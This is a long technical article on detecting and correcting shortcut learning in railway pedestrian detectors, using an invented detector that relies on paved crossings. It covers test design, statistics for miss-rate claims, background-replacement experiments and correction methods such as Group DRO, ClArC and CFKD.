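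Some of the unexplained misses could also come from the generated images, which differ from the real photos that the two detectors were trained on. A more serious problem for finding background cues is that the method can attribute a miss to another factor when a cue also contributed. One of its contrast measures compares the person's average colour with that of a five-pixel border around them. If the detector misses someone in a grey coat standing on grey ballast, the classifier may class them as undetectable because of the low contrast. The miss is then no longer listed as unexplained, even if the absence of paving also lowered the detection score. Hagn and Grau also sorted the misses by properties of the person, such as pose, age and ethnicity, so a pattern in the surface underfoot would have gone unnoticed unless somebody looked at the images. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing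 Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) has a similar limitation, because its model predicts pedestrian detection errors from recorded information about each scene and so can't identify a factor that nobody recorded.

### Cues that arrive with a pretrained network

Counting surfaces in the project's own images does not settle whether the detector could have learned to use paving. Engineers usually start from a network that has already learned general features from millions of other images, and those features can include cues from those images.

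Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such cues in networks pretrained without labels for the later task. Their method, BiLRP, extends LRP from one image to two. It divides the similarity that a network assigns to two images among pairs of locations, one in each image, to show which parts made the network treat the images as similar. With photos of garbage trucks, a logo in the corner contributed to the similarity for CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, while two other networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the trucks. With photos of fish, all three networks responded to the people in the pictures and hardly at all to the fish.

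The researchers then trained simple classifiers on these features. CLIP's accuracy in classifying types of truck fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent when they put the logo on every image, so that the logo could no longer help distinguish the types. For types of fish, they kept only photos with people in them and rebalanced the classes. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 percent, and Barlow Twins' accuracy fell from 83.1 to 75.6 percent.

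Kauffmann and colleagues blame the pretraining method more than the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins train a network to match two crops of the same photo. If the photo shows a person and a fish, the network can match the crops by the person in the middle, without representing the fish well. A classifier built on this network therefore gets strong features for people and weak ones for fish, and even a mild link between people and certain fish in the project's data can mislead it. A railway engineer who found only a slight link between paving and people might dismiss it as harmless, not knowing that the pretrained network represents paving well and small figures on ballast badly.

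Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem either. The team trained a COVID-19 classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, a medical network, using X-rays from two sources. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 percent. It classified every image from one source correctly, but in the other source it labelled 40 percent of the patients without COVID-19 as having it. BiLRP, which used no record of where the images came from, traced the similarity between COVID-19 images to text printed on the X-rays.

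These results may overstate the risk for a train. Each test added a simple classifier to a finished network, whereas engineers often continue training the whole detector on railway images, which can weaken inherited cues. The drops of roughly 4 to 8 points in the truck and fish tests are also moderate. But inherited features affect the search for a cue as well as the detector. If engineers group missed people by the features of a network that hardly represents the ground, or tag the images with a model built on CLIP, the tool may miss the cue they are looking for.

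### Searching for the paving

The invented test set has only seven misses, so the engineers should begin by looking at all of them. They would find that five of the seven people are standing on ballast. To judge whether that is unusual, they need to know how common ballast is among the 993 people the detector found, which they can estimate by labelling a random sample of 100. Only about 5 of those 100 would be standing on ballast. Finding ballast in 71 percent of the misses but 5 percent of the detections is a strong lead, and it takes 107 labels. However, someone has to notice the ground first, which is more likely if the engineers list everything the seven photos have in common before forming a theory.

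The detector's scores contain more information than its misses, because most people on ballast are still detected but score lower than their visibility would suggest. The engineers could adapt Hagn and Grau's method to predict each person's score from distance, size and obstruction, and then sort people by how far the actual score falls below the prediction. All 50 people on ballast can then contribute to the pattern, not just the 5 whom the detector missed. Leaving contrast out of the prediction at first would keep it from masking the effect of the surface, although the engineers would later have to separate the two effects.

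None of these methods works if nobody in the test set stands on ballast, because there are then no misses or low scores to find. Heatmaps of people at crossings could still show relevance on the paving, but clustering would not single it out. The engineers would have to look at where people stand in the training data. In one of Hagn's experiments, a segmentation network labelled the road beneath a pedestrian as pavement but labelled the rest of the road correctly. A plot of pedestrian positions in its training images showed two sharp lines, because the scene-generating software had placed people only on the pavements.

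A plot of this kind might not help on a railway, because people at crossings and people on open ballast can both be standing between the rails. But if the recording train logged its position, the engineers could compare the log with a map of level crossings to learn roughly which people stood on paving, without labelling the surface in any image.

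## Which tests measure the effect of the background?

The engineers of the invented detector have strong reason to suspect the ballast, because five of the seven people it missed were standing on it. They don't yet know how much the ballast contributed to those misses, or how often the detector fails on ballast in general. Seven tests can help, listed below roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Digitale Schiene Deutschland (2024) likewise leaves costly field tests of automated trains until the system is fully developed.

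| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the data by site, route and recording day | Memorised places and conditions | Cues that all the sites share |
| 2. Measure recall for each background group | Backgrounds on which the detector does badly | The cause, and any group without a label |
| 3. Replace the background | The effect of the background on the same person | Cues that nobody thought of replacing |
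| 4. Remove the person and keep the scene | Scenes that trigger a detection on their own | Cues that work only together with a body |
| 5. Insert a person into new scenes | Failures in places where nobody was recorded | Failures that a conspicuous insertion hides |
| 6. Render people and backgrounds independently | Combined effects, such as ballast at long range | Anything the simulator leaves out |
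| 7. Stage encounters on a real track | Errors in the edited and simulated tests | Rare failures, and most locations |

### Splitting the data

If engineers split a dataset at random, nearly identical pictures end up in both the training and the test set. For example, the 12,205 frames that Tagiew and colleagues published as RailGoerl24 come from 61 video sequences. A model could do well on a random split of these frames by memorizing the actors and where they stood. Engineers therefore have to keep each sequence within one set, and preferably each route and recording day too, since pictures from one day share the weather and light and often show the same track workers.

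It helps to hold out routes and days separately. If recall falls on new routes but not on new days along known routes, the model has probably learned something about the places. RailGoerl24 covers one site on one day, so engineers can't divide it this way, but they can keep all of it for testing.

The split does little to expose the invented detector's fault. All the lines have paved crossings, so the overall miss rate would stay close to 0.69 percent. Engineers still need to make the split first, because every later result would look too good if the detector recognised its test images.

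### Comparing people who are equally hard to see

The engineers now label the surface under all 1,000 people in the test set. The detector missed 2 of the 950 people on paving and 5 of the 50 on ballast. The miss rate on ballast is 10 percent, but with so few people the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 22 percent. The people on ballast may also have been farther away or partly hidden, so the surface might not have caused the misses.

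A set of error categories for pedestrian detection helps to separate these explanations. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, a paper first presented at a workshop in 2022, sorted 2,549 pedestrians in the validation images of CityPersons:

| Category | Pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Clearly visible and near | 348 |
| Clearly visible and farther away | 1,269 |
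| Hidden mainly by objects | 364 |
| Hidden mainly by other people | 438 |
| Hidden by both | 130 |

The paper calls clearly visible people "background" if they are more than 22 metres away, so the term refers to their distance and not to their surroundings. A car needs 22 metres for automatic emergency braking from 30 km/h, including a processing delay and a margin. A train at 70 km/h needs about 236 metres to brake under the earlier assumptions, so by the same rule nearly everyone a camera can make out would count as near.

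False alarms have their own categories: boxes of the wrong size, boxes slightly out of place, and *ghost detections*, which have no pedestrian nearby. Feifel and colleagues consider ghost detections the most disruptive because a vehicle might brake for them on an empty road.

The categories changed the comparison between detectors. The team trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs. On the usual benchmark, the best design had an average miss rate of 9.1 percent and the worst 11.6 percent. For near, clearly visible pedestrians, the same two designs had miss rates of 3.8 and 4.5 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. The gap was wider on the benchmark because it consists largely of distant people. A comparison of paving with ballast could mislead in the same way unless the engineers make it within each category. The categories don't include the surroundings, so the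 engineers also have to label the surface.

A detector's poor results on one group of railway images can be hard to interpret. Fraunhofer's final report on the safe.trAIn project describes a test of the person detector, at an intermediate stage of development, on images from RailSem19. The detector found 849 of 4,995 people, or 17 percent, and produced 69 false alarms. Many of the missed people were tiny, and the analysts assumed that the detector could ignore anyone less than 30 pixels tall but should not miss anyone of 36 pixels. They also found that the detector was weak in inner-city scenes and suggested that the project might exclude such areas from the operational design domain, although regional trains have to enter cities. City scenes contain crowds as well as unfamiliar surroundings, and the grouping doesn't separate their effects.

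### How many people each group needs

Suppose the engineers want to claim that the detector misses fewer than 1 percent of people on ballast. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of n independent encounters without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 percent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

They therefore need 299 encounters on ballast without a miss. With one miss, they need 473 encounters in total, and with two, they need 628. The 50 people on ballast in the test set were too few to support the claim, because even detecting all of them would only have shown a miss rate below 5.8 percent.

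The engineers need 299 encounters for each background group for which they make the claim, so two surfaces require 598. Drawing 299 people from the existing test set would not be enough, because only about 15 of them would be on ballast. Testing more groups does not increase the number needed in each, provided that every group must pass.

A good detector can easily fail this test. On paving, the invented detector misses only 0.2 percent of people, but its chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss is 55 percent. Testers should therefore plan for 473 or 628 encounters and decide in advance how many misses to allow, because adding encounters only after a miss would weaken the claim.

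An *encounter* here is one person or group at one place and time, from when they come into view until the train stops or passes. The detector misses someone if it fails to report them by the last point at which the train could still stop. Frames from the same encounter don't count separately, because a detector that finds or misses someone in one frame will probably do the same in the next.

Statisticians estimate how much independent information N frames contain as

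N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same encounter. RailGoerl24 has about 200 frames per sequence. If ρ were 0.5, an invented value, its 12,205 frames would be worth about 121 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would be worth 61. A detector that found everybody in 12,205 independent frames would have a miss rate below 0.025 percent with 95 percent confidence. With 61 encounters, the same perfect record shows only that the rate is below 4.8 percent. Even 61 may be too generous, since the sequences share one site and one day.

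In Feifel and colleagues' study, 37 of the 44 detectors found all 348 near pedestrians at a low enough threshold. This result does not establish a miss rate below 1 percent, because the team chose each threshold using the same pedestrians, and people in the same picture are not independent encounters. The low thresholds also produced ghost detections, about one for every two images even for the detector with the fewest.

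### Replacing the background

Grouping compares different people on different surfaces, whereas replacing the background compares each person with themselves. Let dᵢ be 1 if the detector reports person i and 0 if it doesn't. The *paired effect* is

eᵢ = dᵢ(original background) − dᵢ(new background).

Each person's score is 1 if the new background makes the detector miss them, −1 if it makes the detector find them after missing them before, and 0 if the result stays the same. The average score over all n people is the drop in recall. Distance, posture and clothing can't explain the drop because they stay the same.

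When a model scores lower on an edited picture, the editing itself might be the cause, rather than the new background. The picture may have a hard edge around the person, a missing shadow or a slightly different sharpness, and any of these could lower the score. *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025) shows a street scene in which some speckled noise was enough to make a state-of-the-art detector miss the pedestrian directly in front of the car. Research on forged photographs has a related problem. According to *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026), a forgery detector can appear accurate because it reacts to the processing rather than to the replaced background, so the paper includes control images that have gone through matching processing.

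The equivalent control for the railway is to replace the paving with different paving. The picture goes through the same editing, but the type of background stays the same. If E is the average paired effect, then

effect of the surface = E(ballast) − E(other paving).

Here is an invented result for 400 people who were standing on paved crossings:

| Version of the picture | People detected | Paired effect |
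|---|---|---|
| Original paving | 399 | – |
| Other paving | 395 | 1.0 point |
| Ballast | 371 | 7.0 points |
| Ballast adjusted to the contrast of the paving | 375 | 6.0 points |

The edit itself accounts for 1 point of the 7-point drop, and the surface accounts for the other 6. Suppose the model detected 25 people on the other paving but not on ballast, and only one on ballast but not on the other paving. If the surface made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

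The last row gives the results of a test of whether poor contrast explains the misses on ballast. The engineers adjust the brightness and colour of the ballast until the person stands out as clearly as before. This reduces the surface effect only from 6 to 5 points, so contrast seems to explain little of it. Ballast also has a rougher texture, which this adjustment doesn't remove. The gap in the ordinary test set was 9.8 points. The part of that gap beyond the surface effect could come from differences between the people, or from chance, given that only 50 of them stood on ballast.

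Counting only detections understates how much the model depends on the background, because the table leaves out scores that fall but stay above the threshold. The engineers should also average the change in score, and they should use pictures of ballast from many lines so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual patch.

Generative image editors have made such tests much cheaper, but they introduce new artefacts. *HorizonWeaver* (2026), an editing system for driving scenes, was built partly because existing editors do not reliably preserve the rest of a scene full of vehicles, pedestrians and signs. Its pixel differences are up to 45.5 percent smaller than those of recent editors, but it may still alter a distant person. A simple precaution is to copy the person's original pixels back into the edited picture. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), a study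 of vehicle detection, tries two ways of reducing artefacts: blurring to even out differences in sharpness, and a second generative pass over the whole image. Railway engineers who use either method need to apply it equally to the paving and ballast versions.

They can also run the detector on generated pictures before changing anything relevant to the test. *SceneCrafter* (2025) edits the weather, time of day and vehicles in driving scenes. In the paper's tests, which used existing perception models without retraining them, a segmentation network behaved similarly on real and generated images. That is encouraging, but measuring an effect of 6 points requires a more precise comparison.

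Replacing paving with paving does not rule out that the editor draws paving well and ballast badly. Using a second editor of a different kind helps. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), a study of how people and AI models describe scenes, regenerated all 1,306 edited scenes with an older type of image generator, and its main finding held. The engineers can also reverse the edit by moving the 50 people on ballast onto paving. A detector that relies on paving should then find some of the people it had missed, whereas bad editing would lower recall in both directions.

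### Removing the person, or adding one

Testing the detector on the same scene without the person measures its response to the background alone. If it still detects a person on the empty crossing, the background is causing a false alarm. Engineers should also record scores below the detection threshold, because a post in the same place could raise one of them above it and cause a false alarm.

Editing a person out of a scene can leave their shadow or reflection behind. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compared three tools for removing objects from driving scenes. ObjectClear was rated highest, largely because it removed shadows, reflections and glare along with the object. The researchers also manually checked the masks that marked what to remove.

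*What Do They See?* (2026) systematically removes objects from a set of driving scenes, producing one copy of each picture for every detected object, with only that object missing. According to the paper, photorealistic filling makes it possible to attribute a change in the model's output to the missing object rather than to rendering artefacts. Such filling disturbs a model less than a black rectangle would, but a picture that looks natural to a person can still contain traces that affect the model. On a railway, testers can often use unedited frames instead, because the recording train has probably passed the same crossing when nobody was there.

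Removing the person from an image can't reveal a cue that matters only when a person is present, but testers can also remove other objects and leave the person in place. Removing the crossing barrier, for example, tests whether the detector relies on it, just as painting out a dog revealed that a model used the dog as a cue for frisbees.

Inserting people solves a different problem, which is that the data contain hardly anyone on open ballast. *SynRailObs* (2025) takes images from internet videos filmed on moving trains, in places from Europe to Asia, and keeps only those without people, vehicles or bicycles. It then adds generated obstacles, including types of people who rarely appear in public datasets, such as maintenance workers. In *RailSyn*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a diagnosis to help decide which images of foreign objects on railways to generate.

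The main danger with insertion is that it can overstate a detector's performance. A figure that is slightly too sharp or too large stands out, so the detector finds it on any surface. Engineers can use the rails to set the figure's size, because standard-gauge rails are 1.435 metres apart. Where the rails appear 40 pixels apart, a person 1.7 metres tall should be about 47 pixels high. The engineers should also insert the same figures into paved and ballasted scenes and compare the results. An artefact that occurs equally in both will have little effect on the difference between them, though it may still hide misses in both.

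### Synthetic scenes and the virtual test field

Edited photographs limit the engineers to scenes that somebody has recorded. If they render the scenes from scratch, they can combine every person with every background. For example, 20 figures, 10 surfaces, 6 distances and 5 kinds of light make 6,000 pictures. Every figure appears equally often on every surface, so no feature of the figures is correlated with ballast. The traffic-sign study used random surroundings for the same reason. The engineers can also see whether ballast causes misses at every distance or only beyond a certain distance, such as 150 metres. It is still an open question whether an effect has the same size in real pictures.

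Railway researchers were using generated scenes before the current editors appeared. *Towards Scenario-based Safety Validation for Autonomous Trains with Deep Generative Models* (2023) tested a network that labels rail scenes and used generative models to make a limited number of test cases more representative.

Safe.trAIn built a *virtual test field*, software that automatically runs tests on recorded and synthetic data. It did so because test runs in normal rail traffic are possible only to a limited extent and take great effort. According to Siemens Mobility's final report on safe.trAIn, the software loads the test data and the current model, runs the detection system, calculates measures such as precision and recall, and passes the results to the tool that manages the safety evidence. It can test single components, several components together or the complete system. When engineers change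 the model, the process repeats the tests and updates the affected evidence.

The project described its tests at three levels of detail. Applied to the invented detector, they might look like this:

| Level | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Functional: a description in words | A person stands on the track in daylight |
| Logical: ranges of values | Distance 50 to 300 m; surface paving or ballast |
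| Concrete: one test | Distance 180 m; surface ballast |

An unlabelled cue is most likely to be missed at the logical level, where the test variables are listed. If nobody lists the ground surface as a variable, the simulator will use whatever surface its designers chose, perhaps the same one in every scene. A model could then pass thousands of tests without any comparison between paving and ballast. *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain* calls for testing across all relevant conditions, with each result traceable to a requirement. That would expose the omission only if one of the requirements mentions the surface.

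Some virtual tests deliberately leave out appearance. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) uses simple volumes in place of realistic obstacles. Such tests are useful for checking whether a vehicle stops in time, but not what a person detector has learned from photographs.

Assessors from Germany's TÜV inspection organisations found safe.trAIn's approach plausible, with the reservation that the system was a prototype. They assessed the method, so their verdict doesn't show that the detector was independent of the background. The real recordings for the test field came from a railway site in Berlin-Spandau, where the train approached dummies of people and cars. According to Fraunhofer's report, the data from this site contained only two people, too few to test person detection.

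### Staged encounters on a real track

The last step checks whether the effect measured in edited pictures also occurs with a real camera, ballast and light. On a test track with both paving and ballast, the engineers place the same person on each surface in turn, at the same distance and as close together in time as possible. They change the order from pair to pair so that changing light doesn't consistently bias the comparison towards one surface.

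A train can't drive towards a person to make test recordings. In RailGoerl24, the train always moved away from the actors, and Tagiew and colleagues say that the recordings are therefore unsuitable for testing systems that process whole sequences from an approaching train. For the paired test, the train can stand still.

With dummies, engineers can test a real approach, but a detector may not recognize the dummies as people. Safe.trAIn also developed a method that flags objects unlike any of the classes it knows, and at the Spandau site the method flagged a person-like figure on the track. According to Fraunhofer's report, such results occurred partly because the method had learned its classes from real images, which the dummies often didn't resemble. If a person detector misses a dummy on ballast, engineers should therefore first check whether it detects the same dummy on paving.

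A few pairs can be enough to confirm the effect. Suppose that in 20 pairs, each with a different actor, the score is on average 0.28 lower on ballast, and the drop has a standard deviation of 0.15 across pairs. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average drop is then 0.21 to 0.35, which includes the drop of 0.3 in the first example.

A trial of this size can't show that the detector misses fewer than 1 percent of people on ballast. At 20 encounters a day, the 299 needed would take 15 days for one surface, and they would all share the same track and many of the same actors. Independent encounters have to come from many places, but trains in ordinary service rarely meet anyone on open ballast. Until enough recordings exist, the engineers can claim only the miss rate that their number of encounters supports, such as below 3 percent after 100 encounters with no misses.

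## What can be done once the dependence is confirmed?

The engineers of the invented detector know that replacing paving with ballast under the same people lowers recall by 6 points. They can change the model so that it relies less on the paving, or change the rest of the system so that a miss is less likely to end in a collision. A lower speed limit can take effect the same day. Retraining takes longer, partly because the engineers have to repeat the background-change test and the recall measurements on each surface before a train can use the new model.

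### Changing the training images

The most direct repair is to collect the missing combinations. In the invented training data, 90 percent of the paved regions contain a person, but only 5 percent of the ballast regions do. Adding 850 people on ballast and 850 empty crossings would bring both shares to about 50 percent, so the surface would no longer help predict whether a person is present. Empty crossings cost almost nothing to collect because a train records them on every journey. People on ballast are more expensive because the scenes have to be staged. Adding only empty crossings would take about 17,000 more pictures to make the shares equal, and the training data would still contain just 50 people on ballast.

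This repair needs only the usual bounding boxes and a record of where each picture was taken. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests on bird images, it more than doubled accuracy in the worst-performing group with just 240 exceptions in the training set.

Engineers can also cut people out of the training images and paste them onto random backgrounds, which requires a mask of every person but no label for the surface. In Sielemann and colleagues' traffic-sign network, training on random surroundings lowered the error rate by 0.03 percentage points in random surroundings and raised it by 0.01 points in the usual ones. The effect could be larger for distant people, who are harder to recognise than signs.

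Random changes that don't target the background are less dependable. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to randomly vary the training pictures for five classification tasks. Accuracy averaged over the groups rose from 51.3 to 63.1 percent on one task and from 51.1 to 54.9 percent on another, but didn't change on the other three.

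### Changing the training objective

Engineers can also keep the same images and change the training formula. One remedy, which Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender describe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, is to penalise attribution outside the object. In a simple form, the quantity to minimise becomes

ℓ + λ Σₚ (1 − m(p)) · a(p)²,

where ℓ is the ordinary error, m is the object mask, a(p) is the attribution of pixel p, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every training image needs a mask. Delzer and Bender did not include this penalty in their experiments, so its gain is unknown under the conditions they tested. It also inherits the blind spots of attribution maps. Bender and colleagues point out that these maps can miss a dependence on colour or scale and can't highlight a feature that is absent. In a picture of a person on ballast,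 the missing paving has no pixels to penalise, so the correction has to come from the pictures taken at crossings.

A second remedy is to train for the background group with the highest error. Suppose the average error is 0.1 for the 950 people on paving and 0.9 for the 50 on ballast. The overall average is only 0.14, which hides the high error on ballast. Group DRO multiplies each group's error by a weight that grows while that group is doing badly, so training concentrates on ballast. The method needs a surface label for every training and validation image. It also fails if the network has memorised the 50 people on ballast, because their training error is then close to zero, leaving nothing to correct. Users therefore combine it with strong limits on the size of the network's weights and stop training early.

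Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is a related method that takes less compute because it retrains only the network's last layer, using a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. This assumes that the earlier layers already represent the body well and that the last layer only gives too much weight to the paving.

### Suppressing the cue inside the network

If the engineers know which internal features carry the cue, they can remove it there. P-ClArC does this in two steps. It first compares the features that one layer computes for images with the cue and images without it, which gives a direction v that stands for the cue. It then replaces each image's features a by

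a′ = a − v(v · a) + v(v · z),

where v has length 1 and z is the average for images without the cue. In an invented case with two features, of which the second measures paving, v is (0, 1). If a is (3, 5) and z is (2, 1), then a′ is (3, 1). The first feature stays the same, and every image ends up with the same amount of "paving".

Suppression alone would be the wrong correction for the invented detector, because setting everyone to the ballast level would lower the scores of people at crossings without raising those of people on ballast. The engineers would then have to retrain the later layers so that the body alone is enough for a high score. The same features may also be needed for another task. In a network that detects people and track together, the track detector needs information about ballast, so the suppression should apply only to the part that detects people.

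RR-ClArC uses the same direction v but does not edit the features. It continues training with a penalty on how much the score changes when the features move along v. Both methods need cue labels only for a representative sample of images.

### Generating counterexamples

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates the missing images. For each training image, a generator searches for a small, realistic change that flips the model's prediction. A teacher, which can be a person, then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training set with the original label, and the model is retrained.

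For the invented detector, the generator might start with an image of a person on a paved crossing and change the surface under their feet to ballast, which causes the detector to miss the person. The teacher still detects the person, so the engineers get a correctly labelled image of a person on ballast without having suspected the surface beforehand. The method needs no cue labels. Bender and colleagues found that it still worked when the training data contained no exceptions, a case in which the methods based on group or cue labels could not be applied.

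They tested it on five tasks with strong cues, using 1,000 images for each of the first four:

| Average accuracy over the groups (%) | Original | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square (cue: background brightness) | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling (cue: watermark) | 51.3 | 53.0 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (cue: gender) | 72.7 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
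| Cancer in tissue (cue: hospital's colour cast) | 55.3 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Stage of an egg follicle (cue: its size) | 65.9 | 73.3 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The teacher's judgment is essential. In a separate test on the squares, a teacher that accepted or rejected images at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. The generator matters just as much. On the tissue images, three older generators left accuracy unchanged or reduced it.

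Most of these classifiers were trained from scratch, whereas railway engineers usually start from a pretrained network. On the tissue images, CFKD raised accuracy by 23.4 points for a network trained from scratch, but by 2.7 and 4.6 points for two classifiers built on a large pretrained model. Those two were more accurate to begin with, so they had less room to improve.

### How the corrections perform with scarce data

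Delzer and Bender compared the same five methods in 2026 on nine datasets, made from the same five tasks. Eight of them had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the smallest groups contained just 8 and 2. Seven of the nine uncorrected classifiers got every training image right, yet four were right less than 10 percent of the time in their worst group on new images. These are the averages of the published results over all nine datasets, with perfect labels for the methods that need them:

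| Method | Labels needed | Average over the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | group, for a small balanced set | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | group, for every image | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | cue, for a sample | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | cue, for a sample | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | a teacher's verdict on each generated image | 84.1% | 63.4% |

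CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets. Bender helped to develop the method, and the CFKD results match those of the 2025 paper to the decimal wherever the two overlap, so this is not independent confirmation. The teacher was also unusually good, because it was a second model trained on data without the spurious link. A project that had such a model could use it in place of the faulty one. With human teachers, four generated images for each of 1,000 originals would mean 4,000 judgments. CFKD also failed on one version of the tissue data, for reasons Delzer and Bender could not find. Average accuracy there stayed at 75.4 percent, while accuracy for the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 percent.

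DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images that the classifiers had mostly memorised. It gained 10 points on the follicle data, where it had 93 images per group instead of 8.

Perfect labels are rare in practice, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and in one small group only 20 percent of the labels were correct. With SpRAy's labels, the follicle classifier scored 68.8 percent after RR-ClArC, compared with 72.5 percent without any correction. For a cue such as ballast, which anyone can see in a photo, labelling by hand is the safer choice.

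Choosing the settings for each correction was also a weak point, because two validation images per group are too few to tell a good setting from a lucky one. On the follicle data, the setting chosen for P-ClArC scored 76.6 percent on the test images, while another that ranked lower in validation would have scored 81.1 percent. Railway engineers with 50 examples of people on ballast should therefore keep a good part of them for validation, even though this leaves the correction fewer examples to learn from.

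All of these tests used binary classifiers, and most of the images were small. None measured missed detections, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for a person detector.

### Why a cleaner heatmap does not prove a repair

After a correction, the heatmap often shows more attribution on the person and less on the paving. This is weak evidence of reduced background dependence if the correction penalised attribution outside the person, because training then optimised the heatmap itself. The network may still use the paving in a way that the explanation method doesn't register, such as through a slight change in overall colour.

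Even without such a penalty, a set of clean maps can mislead. Delzer and Bender note that some explanations look valid only because the cue is missing from those images. For example, a detector that relies on paving will produce good maps for the people it finds on ballast. Delzer and Bender also found that readable heatmaps did not reliably help SpRAy to separate the groups, while some ugly ones did, so a map's appearance is a poor guide to how much information it holds.

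A correction has to change how the model's output responds to the background. Bender and colleagues tested for this by generating counterexamples again after the correction. Before it, the generator could flip a classifier's answer by changing the background or the watermark. Afterwards, in the examples they show, it had to change the square or the smile. These counterexamples are better evidence than a heatmap because each one shows a change that altered the model's answer, but a few selected examples can't show how often changing the old cue still alters it.

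### Two designs for railways

Engineers can also choose a network that is less able to use the background. In *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*, Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023) limited the *receptive field*, the patch of image the network uses to classify one pixel, to a width of 21 pixels. They trained it to recognise track using railway images without obstacles, with ordinary photos of other things as examples of "not track". In operation, a map and the train's position show where the track should be in the image, and anything there that doesn't look like track counts as an obstacle.

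The test used 7,142 railway pictures with objects pasted onto the track. The small network had an F1 score of 0.863, while DeepLabV3, a deeper network with a far larger receptive field, reached 0.535. DeepLabV3 missed small obstacles and those with colours like the ballast, apparently because it had learned to classify whatever lies between two rails as track. Its training images had contained nothing else there.

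The receptive field probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the small design still scored 0.832 with a field of 51 pixels. Pasted objects may also favour a network that looks only at small patches. The researchers smoothed the edges and matched the brightness, but any remaining seam wouldn't look like track.

The design is still instructive for the invented detector, because unfamiliar surroundings make this network report obstacles that aren't there, whereas they make the person detector miss people. The network raised false alarms on sand between the rails, which was rare in its training data. An unnecessary stop is usually better than missing a person, but a line with many sandy stretches would be hard to operate. The network also doesn't detect anything outside the mapped track, including a person about to step onto it.

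Prototype networks are instead designed to make the evidence visible. The original version, presented in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), learns a set of typical image parts called prototypes. As *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) describes, the network divides a new image into a grid of features, finds the closest match to each prototype, and combines the similarities into a score for each class. If one of the prototypes for "person" were a patch of paving, an engineer could see it and remove it.

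*Interpretable Railway Object Classification Using Part-Prototype Networks* (2026) applies this design to obstacles and pedestrians in OSDaR23, a public railway dataset. It reports that carefully chosen variations of the training images improved precision, recall and F1, and that the prototypes looked robust. But a prototype that looks right can still mislead, as a clean heatmap can. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) found that in earlier networks of this kind a prototype responds to the entire image, even though the user is shown only a small part. A prototype that seems to show a torso could therefore still respond to the ground. The paper proposes a modified design to fix this. Classification is also easier than detection, because the network is given an object that has already been found.

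### What removing context can cost

The main objection to all these repairs is that a small or distant person is hard to recognise without the surroundings. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives a good reason to take this seriously, noting that models tend to pick up a spurious cue when the relevant features are noisier than the cue. This is probably the case for a distant person on paving.

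In a railway study by Brucker and colleagues, narrowing the local network's receptive field from 21 to 13 pixels lowered F1 from 0.863 to 0.836, so the field can be too narrow. They also built versions that generate an obstacle-free picture of the whole scene and compare it with the real one. The best of these coped with grass and sand that the local network or simpler versions misjudged, but failed when an obstacle covered much of the image. Their best F1 score was 0.857, slightly below the local network's, and Brucker and colleagues suggest that the local network may be preferable for safety because it has fewer ways to fail. In this study, removing most of the context helped overall but did harm in particular places. Neither these results nor those of the correction methods are broken down by distance, so how much recall a repair would lose for people 200 metres away remains unmeasured.

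Corrections can also take accuracy from the groups that were doing well. On one version of the squares, Group DRO got about half of the rare group right after nearly all of it had been wrong, but it lost some accuracy in the common groups. Such a loss can be worth accepting, and an ordinary test set may hide this. Suppose a repair raises the invented detector's recall on ballast from 90 to 99 percent and lowers it on paving from 99.8 to 99.2 percent:

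| Illustrative miss rates | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Test set (5% of people on ballast) | 0.69% | 0.81% |
| Operation (40% of people on ballast) | 4.12% | 0.88% |

Judged by the test set, the repair made the detector worse. In operation it cuts the misses by almost four fifths.

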